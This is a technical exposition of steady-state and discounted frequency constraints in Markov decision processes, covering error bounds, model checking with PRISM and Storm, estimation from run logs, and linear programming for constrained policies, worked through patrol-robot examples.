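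The long-run share of steps spent in a set of states equals the expected number of visits per episode divided by the expected episode length, provided that every episode restarts under the same conditions and the expected length is finite. The discounted visit share is the special case in which an episode ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. The expected length is then 1/(1 − γ), and dividing by it gives the factor 1 − γ in the definition.

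Suppose a delivery robot's episode ends when it hands over its parcel, and the operator permits two bumps into furniture per delivery. If the robot bumps into furniture twice in a 40-step delivery, the frequency of bumps is 0.05 per step. If it learns to finish in 10 steps and still bumps into furniture twice, it stays within the limit, but the frequency rises to 0.2. Over 1,000 steps, it now makes 100 deliveries instead of 25, and 200 bumps instead of 50. An operator who counts damage per parcel has no reason to complain, but the people who share the building with the robot do, because there are four times as many bumps in the same number of steps.

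The formula divides the expected number of visits per episode by the expected episode length, which isn't the same as averaging the ratio over episodes. If every episode includes two visits, and half of the episodes last 10 steps and the other half 70, the long-run frequency is 2/40 = 0.05. The average of the separate ratios is 0.114, because it gives short and long episodes equal weight.

An operator can impose a frequency bound on episodic work without any ratio. The condition f(L) ≤ u is equivalent to

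(expected visits per episode) − u · (expected episode length) ≤ 0,

so the agent pays 1 − u for each step in L and receives u for each step elsewhere, and its expected total per episode must not be positive. With u = 0.05 the slow deliveries come to exactly 0 and the fast ones to 1.5, which breaks the limit.

All of this assumes that the restarts continue after training, but often they don't. If the robot near the stairwell trains in episodes of 40 steps, it spends an expected 0.77 steps per episode in the stairwell, a frequency of 0.019. Once it works without restarts, it eventually gets trapped there, so the long-run frequency is 1. With fixed-length episodes, as with discounting, a low frequency can hide a slow trap.

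### How large the discounting error can be

For many policies the discounted share is a good substitute. The error depends on how long the starting state goes on affecting the agent's behaviour, and the bias function measures this. For a stationary policy with long-run frequency f(L), the bias h(s) is the expected number of visits to L in excess of the long-run rate, added up over an entire run that starts in s:

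h(s) = (p₀ − f(L)) + (p₁ − f(L)) + (p₂ − f(L)) + …

(For periodic chains, read the sum as a Cesàro limit.) The span of the bias is its highest value minus its lowest, in other words the lead in visits that the best starting state has over the worst. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, proves that from any starting state

| discounted visit share − long-run frequency | ≤ (1 − γ) · span(h).

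The proof has two steps. Over the first n steps, the total excess of visits equals the bias of the starting state minus the expected bias of the state reached at step n. This difference is at most the span, so the average over n steps is within span/n of the long-run frequency. The discounted share is a weighted average of these n-step averages, with weight (1 − γ)² · n · γⁿ⁻¹ on the average over n steps. Multiplying each weight by span/n cancels the n, so the weighted errors sum to at most (1 − γ) times the span. Boone states the result for deterministic policies, but the argument uses only the Markov chain, so it also covers randomized policies. The first step also gives the error for episodes of fixed length n.

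If the patrol robot always continues and leaves the dock with probability 0.4, its long-run dock frequency is 0.2, and the gap between the current dock probability and 0.2 halves with every step. Starting in P, the robot falls short of the long-run rate by a total of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … = 0.4 visits. Starting at the dock, it exceeds the rate by 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + … = 1.6 visits, so the span is 1.6 + 0.4 = 2.

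| γ | Discounted dock share, start in P | Start at the dock | Largest error that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.164 | 0.345 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.216 | 0.02 |

At γ = 0.99, the discounted share is within 0.016 of the steady-state share, whichever state the robot starts in. But a robot that exactly meets the operator's floor of 0.2 would fail a discounted floor of 0.2 if it started on patrol and pass if it started at the dock.

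For the stairwell, the span is 1,000, the expected number of steps before the fall. At γ = 0.99 the bound allows an error of 10, which is uninformative because quantities between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, γ would have to be at least 0.99999.

The span is rarely known in advance. Boone shows that for visit counts it is at most the longest expected travel time between two states, provided the policy keeps leading from every state to every other. If that time is at most 50 steps, γ = 0.999 keeps the error below 0.05. *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (2022) gives a bound that needs only the discounted shares. The error is at most the difference between the highest and lowest discounted share over all starting states. In a unichain MDP, this is because the long-run frequency is a weighted average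 of those shares and must lie between them. For the patrol robot at γ = 0.99, the long-run frequency lies between 0.196 and 0.216. For the stairwell, it lies between 0.09 and 1, a range so wide that it is a clear sign γ is too low.

An error in the measured share matters most when an optimizer can exploit it, as in the choice between the open stairwell and the closed corridor. Boone shows that every discounted-optimal policy also has the best long-run average if γ is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse the inferior policies are and on the spans involved. In this example it is 1 − 0.5/1,000 = 0.9995, but direct calculation shows that the corridor is already the better choice from just above γ = 0.999.

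With constraints, the accuracy has to hold for more policies. In *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2024) bound the error of a discounted-optimal policy, in the states it keeps revisiting, using only the span of the best long-run policy. Their bound applies to problems with one reward and no constraint. Yu, Bae and Lee explain that the usual arguments for controlling spans rely on a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value. A constraint may forbid such a policy.

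Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, therefore assume a bound H on the spans of all deterministic policies, for reward and constraint alike, and a bound B on the expected time before any of them settles in its recurrent states. They then solve a discounted problem with a slightly raised floor, so that the long-run floor holds despite the errors from discounting and from estimating the environment. They choose

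1 − γ = εζ / (128 · (B + H)),

where ε is the reward the operator is willing to lose and ζ is a lower bound on how far the most compliant policy exceeds the floor.

For the patrol robot, the continue/rest policy determines both bounds. It takes 10 steps on average to settle at the dock, and its span is also 10. With a floor of 0.2, ζ can be 0.8. For ε = 0.01, the floor rises only from 0.2 to 0.20025, but 1 − γ is about 3 · 10⁻⁶, so the discounted total effectively covers about 320,000 steps. These constants come from a worst-case proof, and the robot with leave probability 0.4 needs far less extreme values. But they show how far the usual γ = 0.99 can be from a value that is guaranteed to work for every candidate policy.

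Wei and colleagues compute a policy that, like the robot that draws lots, randomly picks one deterministic policy at the start of a run, so it meets the long-run floor only in expectation.

### Which limit suits which task

Many tasks end, as when a spacecraft lands or crashes, or a course of medical treatment finishes. These tasks have no long run over which to measure a frequency, so a per-episode limit, or a limit on the probability of failure in an episode, matches what the operator means.

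When failure is permanent and the run never ends, a long-run bound also can't distinguish a reckless policy from an extremely careful one. If the robot falls into the stairwell with probability 0.001 per step, the long-run frequency of the stairwell is 1, and it is still 1 if the probability is one in a billion. The discounted share at γ = 0.99 is 0.09 in the first case and about 10⁻⁷ in the second. An operator who knows how long the robot will be in service can do better than either by bounding the probability of a fall within that many steps.

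Discounting also reflects a real preference when early harm is worse than late harm, for instance because repairs will be cheaper next year. A long-run frequency gives no weight to 10,000 early accidents. But this supports a discounted limit only if γ expresses how the operator values time. In practice γ is often chosen to make learning stable, and it then determines how much future harm the limit ignores, even though nobody decided on that amount. For continuing tasks, Yu, Bae and Lee prefer long-run averages because these averages require neither a final step nor a discount factor. Their example is a wireless transmitter that must minimize average power while keeping average delay below a limit. An operator of such a system who also worries about the early phase can supplement the steady-state bound with a separate cap on early visits.

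The remaining argument for discounting is that it makes learning easier. To estimate discounted values, an algorithm repeatedly replaces each state's value with the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Each round shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ, so they all converge to the same answer. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) explains that the corresponding update for long-run averages doesn't shrink distances in this way, and that its equation has many solutions, because adding a constant to every value gives another one. Software reflects this difference, since the widely used open-source libraries mostly implement limits on discounted totals, according to Wachi and colleagues. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025)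 adds that most methods for constrained learning assume discounting and that their main analytical tools don't carry over to long-run averages.

This advantage shrinks as γ approaches 1 and the discounted limit becomes accurate. At γ = 0.99, the guaranteed error halves every 69 rounds. At the γ given by Wei and colleagues' formula for the patrol robot, it halves about every 220,000 rounds. Methods for long-run averages are improving. In most earlier analyses, the number of samples needed to evaluate a policy grew with the fourth power of a measure of the problem's difficulty. Tian and colleagues reduced this to the square, as in the discounted case, with an algorithm that samples two independent runs of the same policy. Their result covers evaluating a fixed policy, which is easier than finding a good one under constraints.

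## Checking whether a policy meets the bounds

Under a fixed stationary policy, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and an operator who knows the transition probabilities can compute its long-run frequencies exactly. If the operator has only a record of the robot's movements, the frequencies have to be estimated, and the estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly the influence of the chain's earlier states fades.

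### Computing the frequencies from a known model

Suppose the patrol robot starts in a lobby between two wings, each with a patrol area and a dock. At each step in the lobby, it stays there with probability 0.5, enters the north wing's patrol area with probability 0.45, or enters the south wing's with probability 0.05. Once it enters a wing, it cannot leave. In the north wing, it moves from patrol to dock with probability a = 0.1 and back with probability b = 0.9. In the south wing, a = b = 1. The operator wants the robot to spend at least 20% of its time at a dock, no matter which one.

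These numbers already combine the policy with the environment, so they describe the induced chain. The next step is to find the chain's recurrent classes, which depend only on which transitions are possible. Standard graph algorithms find all of them in time proportional to the size of the chain. In this example, the recurrent classes are the two wings. The lobby is transient, so its long-run frequency is 0.

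Within each class, the agent must enter every state as often as it leaves it. This gives the balance equations

f(s) = Σ f(s′) · T_π(s | s′), summed over the states s′ of the class,

together with the condition that the shares in the class add up to 1. With two states the solution for the dock is a/(a + b), which is 0.1 in the north wing and 0.5 in the south wing.

We still need the probability that the robot ends up in each wing. The usual method solves a separate system of equations for each class, which is slow when there are thousands of classes. *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* (Mertens, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) obtains these probabilities for all classes at once from the expected number of visits to each transient state. The robot starts in the lobby and stays there at each step with probability 0.5, so its expected number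 of visits to the lobby, x, satisfies x = 1 + 0.5x, which gives x = 2. It therefore enters the north wing with probability 2 · 0.45 = 0.9 and the south wing with probability 2 · 0.05 = 0.1.

The frequency of a state is its share within its class times the probability of reaching that class.

| State | Share within its class | Probability of reaching the class | Long-run frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
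| North patrol | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| North dock | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| South patrol | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| South dock | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The two docks together have a frequency of 0.14, so the policy violates the floor of 0.2.

Solving the balance equations for the whole chain, without the middle steps, can give the wrong answer because the equations don't account for where the robot starts. In this example, they force the lobby's frequency to 0 and fix the ratio of dock to patrol within each wing, but they don't determine how the robot divides its time between the wings. Half the time in each wing is a valid solution, with a dock share of 0.3. If a solver returned it, the policy would then pass the check even though it violates the bounds. Atia and colleagues note that the equations have a unique solution exactly when the chain has a single recurrent class.

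If the bound has to hold in individual runs, the operator checks each class against it separately. The south wing meets the floor but the north wing doesn't, so only 10% of runs comply. Kučera and Stražovský, in *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, give a typical example, which requires at least 98% of runs to spend at most 3% of their time in dangerous states. A policy meets this requirement if the probabilities of reaching the classes that respect the 3% limit add up to at least 0.98.

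### Asking a model checker

Probabilistic model checkers are programs that automate this procedure. The user supplies a model and a formula, and the program computes whether the formula holds. Continuous stochastic logic is a formal language for properties of Markov chains that run in continuous time, and in 2003 *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* extended it with an operator for steady-state probabilities. The model checker PRISM has the same operator for discrete time, documented in PRISM's *The S Operator*. The requirement on the robot becomes

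S>=0.2 [ "dock" ]

where "dock" is a label on both docks. With S=? in place of S>=0.2, the program returns the frequency itself. PRISM's *Model checking algorithms* lists the steps behind the operator, and they are the ones above: find the recurrent classes, solve each, and compute the probability of reaching each.

The formula is true or false of a starting state. It is false in the lobby and the north wing and true in the south wing. PRISM also allows users to nest it inside a probability, so an operator might try to compute the share of compliant runs with

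P=? [ F S>=0.2 [ "dock" ] ]

in which F means "eventually". For this robot the answer is 0.1, which is correct. But suppose the robot ended up in the south wing with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The expected dock frequency from the lobby would then be 0.7 · 0.1 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.22, the lobby itself would satisfy the inner formula, and the answer would be 1, although 70% of runs settle in the north wing. The safer query is

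P=? [ F P>=1 [ G S>=0.2 [ "dock" ] ] ]

where G means "always". It counts a run only once the run has reached a state from which every possible later state satisfies the bound, and it gives 0.3.

The induced chain no longer shows actions, but rewards can measure how often they are taken. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* gives the query R<=0.7 [ S ], which checks that long-run average power consumption is at most 0.7. In the two-state example, for the policy that returns from patrol with probability 1/6, each step in P can be given a reward of 1/6. The long-run average reward, 0.8 · 1/6 ≈ 0.13, is then the frequency of "return", so R<=0.05 [ S ] checks whether the policy takes that action in at most 5% of steps.

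PRISM accepts its steady-state operator only for Markov chains, so the user has to fix the policy first. Storm, another model checker, writes the same kind of bound as `LRA>=0.2 [ "dock" ]`, where LRA stands for "long-run average". According to Storm's *Properties*, if the model still has a choice of actions, the program tests a lower bound against the smallest value that any policy gives and an upper bound against the largest. For the two-state patrol robot, the smallest dock frequency is 1/11, so the formula is false. This result means only that at least one policy violates the bound, but a user could misread it as proof that every policy does.

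### Numerical answers with a guaranteed error

Solving the equations exactly is impractical for many chains with millions of states, so model checkers often approximate. The power method starts from a guessed distribution, repeatedly applies the chain's transitions to it, and stops when two successive distributions barely differ. Meggendorfer (2023), in *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, showed that this rule can stop the method while its result is still far from correct. On a four-state chain, one of PRISM's engines stopped immediately with frequencies of about 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, although the correct values are about 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9.

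A two-state example shows why. If the current guess for the dock is d and the true frequency is f, one step changes the guess by (a + b)(f − d). With a = 10⁻⁸ and b = 4 · 10⁻⁸, the true frequency is 0.2. A guess of 0.5 changes by only 1.5 · 10⁻⁸, so a program that stops when changes fall below 10⁻⁶ will report 0.5. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) draws the same distinction for approximations taken from a simplified chain, where a bound on how nearly stationary a distribution is does not bound its distance from the true one.

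A safe rule needs lower and upper bounds that converge to the long-run frequency. Meggendorfer gets them by computing, for each starting state in a recurrent class, the probability that the agent is in the target set at step n. The long-run frequency is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. For example, the patrol robot that always continues leaves the dock with probability 0.4. After one step, it is at the dock with probability 0.1 if it started on patrol and 0.6 if it started at the dock. After three steps, these probabilities are 0.175 and 0.3. The gap between them halves with each step and is below 0.01 after seven steps.

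Under return/leave the two values stay at 0 and 1 forever, because the chain is periodic. The remedy is to make the robot stay where it is with some probability α at each step and to multiply its original transition probabilities by 1 − α. This slows the chain without changing the long-run share of time it spends in each state, and the two values then converge.

Mertens and colleagues instead compute the expected number of visits to each state in a recurrent class between two successive returns to a chosen state. For the same robot and the state P, each cycle contains one visit to P and an expected 0.1 · 2.5 = 0.25 visits to the dock, since a stay there lasts 2.5 steps on average. The dock's share is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Their algorithm, now part of Storm, encloses the visit counts between rising lower bounds and falling upper bounds. It also tracks how errors in these counts affect the shares,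 where a relative error of ε becomes at most 2ε/(1 − ε). When they computed visit counts for 62 benchmark models, plain iteration with the usual stopping rule gave 7 wrong results and the version with bounds gave none. They also used the version with bounds to compute the long-run distribution of a chain with 4.8 million states in under half an hour. The guarantee does not yet cover rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

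A policy passes if the whole enclosing interval lies inside the bounds and fails if the whole interval lies outside them. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the program needs more precision. If a robot's dock frequency is exactly the required minimum of 0.2, no amount of precision is enough, because the lower end of the interval only approaches 0.2. Such cases are common because a policy that maximizes reward tends to meet its constraint exactly. Storm can resolve them with exact arithmetic on fractions, though this is much slower on most models.

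Another way out is a certificate, which is a set of numbers that anyone can check by hand. Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs*, start from a classical result for finite chains. Let c(s) be 1 in L and 0 elsewhere. If some function h satisfies

ρ + h(s) ≤ c(s) + Σ T_π(s′ | s) · h(s′)

in every state s, then the frequency of L is at least ρ. With the inequality reversed, it is at most ρ. For the robot above, h(P) = 0 and h(D) = 2 prove the floor of 0.2:

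- in P, 0.2 + 0 ≤ 0 + 0.1 · 2 = 0.2
- in D, 0.2 + 2 ≤ 1 + 0.6 · 2 = 2.2

Adding up the inequalities over n steps shows that the expected number of dock visits is at least 0.2n − 2. Dividing by n gives an average of at least 0.2 − 2/n visits per step, and the 2/n term goes to zero as n grows.

On a chain with infinitely many states, the argument can fail because h can be unbounded. Consider a queue in which, at each step, a customer arrives with probability 1/4 and otherwise the server finishes with one customer, if there is one. The queue is empty 2/3 of the time in the long run, but the function h(x) = 3ˣ − 1.8x, where x is the queue length, satisfies the inequality in every state for the false bound ρ = 0.9. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues add conditions that rule out such functions and can still be checked one transition at a time. A more traditional approach truncates the chain to finitely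 many states. In *A Regeneration-based a Posteriori Error Bound for a Markov Chain Stationary Distribution*, Glynn and Zheng (2025) derive a rigorous bound on the resulting error.

All these guarantees concern the model, whose probabilities may be estimates. Kučera and Stražovský call a policy ε-robust if it still meets its requirement when every transition probability changes by up to ε. The policy of leaving the dock with probability 0.4 is not ε-robust for any ε above 0. If alarms end a patrol with probability 0.09 instead of 0.1, the robot's dock frequency falls to 0.09/0.49 = 0.184. Leaving with probability 0.36 keeps the frequency at 0.2 or more for any alarm probability of at least 0.09. When the alarm probability is 0.1, this change lowers the time on patrol only from 80% to 78%.

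Their definition excludes changes that make an impossible transition possible, and such changes can greatly affect long-run frequencies. If the robot in the north wing could move to the south wing with probability one in a million per step, it would eventually end up there in every run, and the dock frequency would rise from 0.14 to 0.5.

### Judging a recorded run

Without a model, the operator has only a log of where the robot was. No finite log can prove or refute a claim about a limit. Suppose a robot docks 20% of the time but also has a chance of one in a million, at each step, of driving into a storeroom from which it never emerges. Its long-run dock frequency is 0. In a log of 18,400 steps, however, there is a 98% chance that nothing unusual happens. (A bound on the share of time within windows of fixed length would be easier to monitor, but it is a different requirement.)

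Researchers in statistical model checking, which judges systems from simulated or observed runs, face the same obstacle. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) notes that checking properties without a time limit requires some knowledge of the chain, and its own method needs only a lower bound on the probability of any transition that can occur. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) likewise requires a criterion for when a finite stretch of a run is long enough to judge. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, for example, the chance of missing a given exit from a state in 459 visits to that state is at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. The storeroom goes unnoticed only because its probability is far below any minimum the operator could reasonably assume.

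Suppose, then, that the robot really has only the states P and D. How long a log does the operator need? Let p be the true dock frequency and r = 1 − a − b, the factor by which each step multiplies the gap between the current dock probability and p. A robot that is at the dock now will be there again k steps later with probability p + (1 − p)rᵏ, so the covariance between the two observations is p(1 − p)rᵏ. Adding up the covariances over all pairs of steps gives the variance of the observed frequency in a long log of n steps:

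variance ≈ p(1 − p)/n · (1 + 2r + 2r² + …) = p(1 − p)/n · (1 + r)/(1 − r).

If the observations were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The last factor, (1 + r)/(1 − r), accounts for the dependence between steps, which can raise or lower the variance. To estimate p to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, 1.96 standard deviations must equal 0.01, so n = 196² · p(1 − p) · (1 + r)/(1 − r). All the robots in the table dock 20% of the time.

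| Policy | a | b | r | (1 + r)/(1 − r) | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return with probability 1/6; always leave | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.6 | 3,700 |
| return with probability 1/9; leave with probability 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 6,100 |
| always continue; leave with probability 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 18,400 |
| a robot with rarer alarms and longer rests | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 399 | 2,450,000 |

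The robot that always leaves the dock after one step spreads its visits more evenly than independent draws would, so its log is more informative about how often it visits the dock. When stays at the dock are long, most steps repeat the one before, and the log is less informative. An operator who has to demonstrate compliance therefore has a reason to prefer shorter stays when policies earn the same reward.

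In larger models, the correlations may not shrink by a constant factor. A common solution is to cut the log into blocks much longer than the mixing time (the number of steps until the chain's state barely depends on where it started) and estimate the variance from the differences between block averages. But if a robot's true frequency is exactly 0.2, the frequency measured from its log will be below 0.2 about half the time, however long the log is. A log can therefore show convincingly that a policy meets a bound only if the policy's true frequency meets it with some margin.

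The sample sizes above assume that the observed frequency follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true. Chebyshev's inequality needs no such assumption, but for the policy with r = 0.5 it demands 0.48/(0.01² · 0.05) = 96,000 steps instead of 18,400. Carlos León and François Perron proved a sharper bound in 2004 for reversible chains, a class that includes every two-state chain in which both states are recurrent. If the run starts from the long-run distribution,

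Pr(|observed frequency − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε² · (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)),

where λ, for two states, is the larger of r and 0. This gives about 55,300 steps. Both results take r, or an upper limit on it, as given. An operator who estimates r from the same log is back to assuming that the log contains no rare event like the storeroom.

### Early steps and separate classes

The starting state also biases the estimate. For the policy with r = 0.5, starting at the dock adds 1.6 visits in total to the number expected from the long-run rate. Over 18,400 steps, this shifts the estimate by less than 0.0001. Discarding the first ten steps is hardly necessary, though it would reduce the bias a thousandfold.

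The operator should, however, discard a long atypical phase. If technicians test a robot at its dock for 10,000 steps and it then docks 20% of the time, a log of 30,000 steps shows a dock share of 0.47. An operator who doesn't know about the tests will find it hard to decide where to cut. Discarding too little leaves some of the bias, and discarding too much wastes data. Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, stress that cutting an average-cost run short always introduces a bias that can be controlled only through the mixing time. Their task is harder than measuring one frequency, because they estimate the long-term effect of every action in every state. They prove that the number of samples this requires must grow with the cube of the mixing time. For a single frequency in a slowly mixing two-state chain, the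 number grows only in proportion to 1/(a + b).

Discarding more of the log does not help when a chain has several recurrent classes. In the building with two wings, a single log will show a dock frequency close to 0.1 or close to 0.5, depending on the wing, and never the expected value of 0.14. To estimate that value, the operator has to restart the robot in the lobby many times and count how often it goes north. Even if the operator knows the frequencies in both wings exactly, estimating the expected value to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 550 restarts. An operator who cares only about the one robot they own needs just a single long log, which measures the frequency in the wing where that robot has settled.

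## Computing a policy by linear programming

An operator who can check whether a policy meets the constraints must still find one that does, and even the patrol robot has infinitely many policies. If the operator knows the transition probabilities and the MDP is unichain, they can find the best policy that meets the constraints directly by solving a linear program. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum of unknown numbers, subject to equations and inequalities that also use only weighted sums of those numbers.

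### Why policy probabilities are awkward unknowns

The obvious unknowns are the probabilities π(action | s). The long-run frequencies depend on them through the balance equations,

f(s′) = Σ f(s) · π(action | s) · T(s′ | s, action), summed over all states s and their actions,

in which f and π are both unknown and multiply each other. Constraints of this type are called bilinear, and optimization under them is NP-hard in general, as Velasquez notes in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control*.

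The products can also make the set of compliant policies non-convex. For example, if the patrol robot may use "return" in at most 5% of all steps, two policies can both respect this cap while the policy halfway between them far exceeds it.

| Policy | Probability of "return" in P | Probability of "leave" in D | Share of steps that use "return" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly docked | 1 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
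| mostly on patrol | 0.05 | 1 | 0.044 |
| halfway | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.251 |

The first robot has few chances to return because it is rarely on patrol. The second has many chances but seldom returns. The halfway robot also has many chances, and it returns in half of them.

Occupation measures avoid the problem because each entry x(s, a) is a single unknown that replaces the product f(s) · π(a | s). If we average the occupation measures of the first two robots, the share of steps that use "return" is 0.046, the average of 0.048 and 0.044.

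### The program and the policy it yields

With the entries x(s, a) as unknowns, the problem is to maximize the average reward

Σ x(s, a) · R(s, a)

subject to three groups of constraints:

- Flow balance: Σ x(s′, a) over the actions in s′ equals Σ x(s, a) · T(s′ | s, a) over all state-action pairs, for every state s′.
- Total: all the x(s, a) add up to 1, and none is negative.
- Specification: lᵢ ≤ Σ x(s, a) ≤ uᵢ, summed over the states s in Lᵢ and their actions, for every pair (Lᵢ, [lᵢ, uᵢ]).

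Caps on actions and conditional shares are also linear in x, so each adds one inequality. Atia and colleagues trace the linear program without the specification to two 1960 papers, one by Manne and one by De Ghellinck.

To turn a solution into a policy, let x(s) be the sum of x(s, a) over the actions in s, and set

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s).

If this policy induces a Markov chain with a single recurrent class, an agent that follows it visits each state s with frequency x(s). Since x(s, a) = x(s) · π(a | s), flow balance becomes x(s′) = Σ x(s) · T_π(s′ | s), which is the chain's balance equation. With a single recurrent class, the only solution with total 1 is the chain's long-run frequencies. In a multichain MDP, the chain can have several recurrent classes, and x(s) may then differ from the frequency of s.

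A unichain MDP is defined as one in which every deterministic policy has a single recurrent class, and it follows that every randomized policy does too. If a randomized policy had two recurrent classes, choosing one of the actions it uses in each state would give a deterministic policy that never leaves either class once inside. That policy would have at least two recurrent classes, which contradicts the definition.

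Where x(s) = 0, the formula gives 0/0, and the policy can choose any action. The agent may well start in such a state, but it ends up in the single recurrent class whatever it does there.

The program also covers every stationary policy, because each one has an occupation measure that satisfies flow balance. Yu and colleagues cite Altman's 1999 proof that in a unichain MDP the attainable occupation measures are exactly the solutions of the first two groups of constraints. Allowing memory doesn't raise the best expected average, because arrivals in each state and departures from it must still balance in the long run.

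### Solving the patrol robot

The patrol robot has four unknowns. Flow balance at the dock, after x(D, rest) cancels on both sides, is

x(D, leave) = 0.1 · x(P, continue) + x(P, return),

and flow balance in P gives the same equation. The average reward is x(P, continue) + x(P, return), which equals 1 minus the dock frequency. With a dock floor of 0.2, the reward therefore cannot exceed 0.8.

To reach 0.8, the two patrol entries must add up to 0.8 and the two dock entries to 0.2. Flow balance then gives x(D, leave) = 0.08 + 0.9 · x(P, return). Since x(D, leave) can't exceed the dock total of 0.2, x(P, return) can take any value from 0 to 2/15. If x(P, return) = 0, the robot always continues when on patrol, and x(D, rest) = 0.12, so it rests with probability 0.12/0.2 = 0.6 when at the dock. If x(P, return) = 2/15, the robot never rests, and it returns from patrol with probability (2/15)/0.8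 = 1/6.

All the solutions in between also earn 0.8, but they randomize in both states. The operator can choose among the optimal solutions with a second criterion. A cap of 5% on "return" keeps the best reward at 0.8 but rules out the policy that returns with probability 1/6. Or the operator can fix the reward at 0.8 and solve a second program that minimizes x(D, rest). This gives the shortest stays at the dock, which makes compliance easier to demonstrate from the log.

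The robot that rests with probability 0.6 and the robot that draws lots have the same values of x(s, a) in the program, but dividing x(s, a) by x(s) always gives the first robot's policy, which is stationary and meets the floor in almost every run.

Now suppose that the operator wants the robot at the dock at most 5% of the time. Flow balance gives

dock frequency = 0.1 · x(P, continue) + x(P, return) + x(D, rest) ≥ 0.1 · (1 − dock frequency),

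so the dock frequency is at least 0.1/1.1 = 1/11, or about 0.09. The program has no solution, and this short calculation proves that no policy can meet the ceiling. The operator has to relax the ceiling or change the robot. With a better battery, the ceiling of 0.05 becomes attainable once alarms end a patrol with probability 1/19 or less per step.

The program also shows how much a bound lowers the best achievable reward. For any floor l between 1/11 and 1, the best reward is 1 − l, so raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.21 lowers the reward from 0.8 to 0.79. A floor below 1/11 doesn't lower the reward, because continue/leave, the policy with the highest reward, already docks that often. Solvers report the reward lost per unit increase in the floor, here 1, along with the solution, and some learning methods use this rate as a penalty weight. The operator can also use it to calculate how much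 reward would be lost by adding a safety margin against errors in the model.

### Why bounds force randomization

Without a specification, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The patrol robot's attainable occupation measures form a triangle whose corners correspond to continue/leave, return/leave and resting forever (both policies that rest give the same corner). A linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may reach it too.

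Requiring a dock frequency of at least 0.2 cuts off the triangle's continue/leave corner, where the frequency is only 1/11, and creates two new corners on the triangle's edges. These corners correspond to the two policies above, and each mixes the occupation measures of two deterministic policies. For the robot that returns with probability 1/6, the mix is about 73% continue/leave and 27% return/leave.

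The number of equations limits how much the agent needs to randomize. At a corner, there are at most as many nonzero unknowns as independent equations, including every bound that holds with equality. The |S| states give |S| flow equations. One of these follows from the rest, but the requirement that the frequencies sum to 1 brings the count back to |S|. With K bounds, at most |S| + K state-action pairs therefore have a nonzero frequency. Each state that the agent keeps visiting needs one pair, so at most K are left over for randomization. (States that it doesn't keep visiting drop out together with their equations.) Ross proved this limit of K in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. The patrol robot has one bound, and each of its two corner policies uses three pairs, one more than the number of states.

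The limit applies to corner solutions. The simplex method returns one, but an interior-point method may return a solution between corners, whose policy randomizes more than necessary.

An agent with some memory doesn't need to randomize. The patrol robot can count its patrol steps, return on every sixth one and always leave the dock. Alarms or returns then end a quarter of its patrol steps on average, as they do if it returns with probability 1/6, so its dock frequency is again 0.2. For problems with a single constraint, Ross proved that a round-robin type of policy is optimal, and conjectured the same of a "steering" policy, which depends on the whole history but needs very little storage. For example, the robot could track the share of steps it has spent at the dock, returning whenever the share is below 0.2 and continuing its patrol otherwise. *Adaptive Computation of Optimal Nonrandomized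 Policies in Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2009) gives a procedure for computing optimal time-varying, nonrandomized policies when there are several constraints.

### How hard the problem is

Known algorithms solve any linear program in time polynomial in its size. This program has one variable for each state-action pair and about as many equations as there are states and bounds. Finding the best policy for a steady-state specification in a known unichain MDP therefore takes polynomial time.

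Reports of earlier results are less clear, partly because Akshay and colleagues proved three of very different kinds.

| Target | What the agent observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| exact frequency of every state, ergodic MDP | its state | polynomial time |
| exact frequency of every label, ergodic MDP | its state | polynomial space |
| exact frequency of every state | only part of its state | undecidable |

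In the first case, the target fixes every f(s), so only the policy probabilities are unknown and the balance equations are already linear. If the patrol robot must spend exactly 80% of its time on patrol and 20% at the dock, the equation (1 − f)·a = f·b becomes 0.8 · (0.1 + 0.9q) = 0.2 · b. Every solution with probabilities between 0 and 1 gives a suitable policy. Akshay and colleagues first describe a naive version with one unknown for each deterministic policy. For a building with 50 rooms and four actions in each, the naive version would need 4⁵⁰ unknowns, or about 10³⁰, while the version with policy probabilities needs 200.

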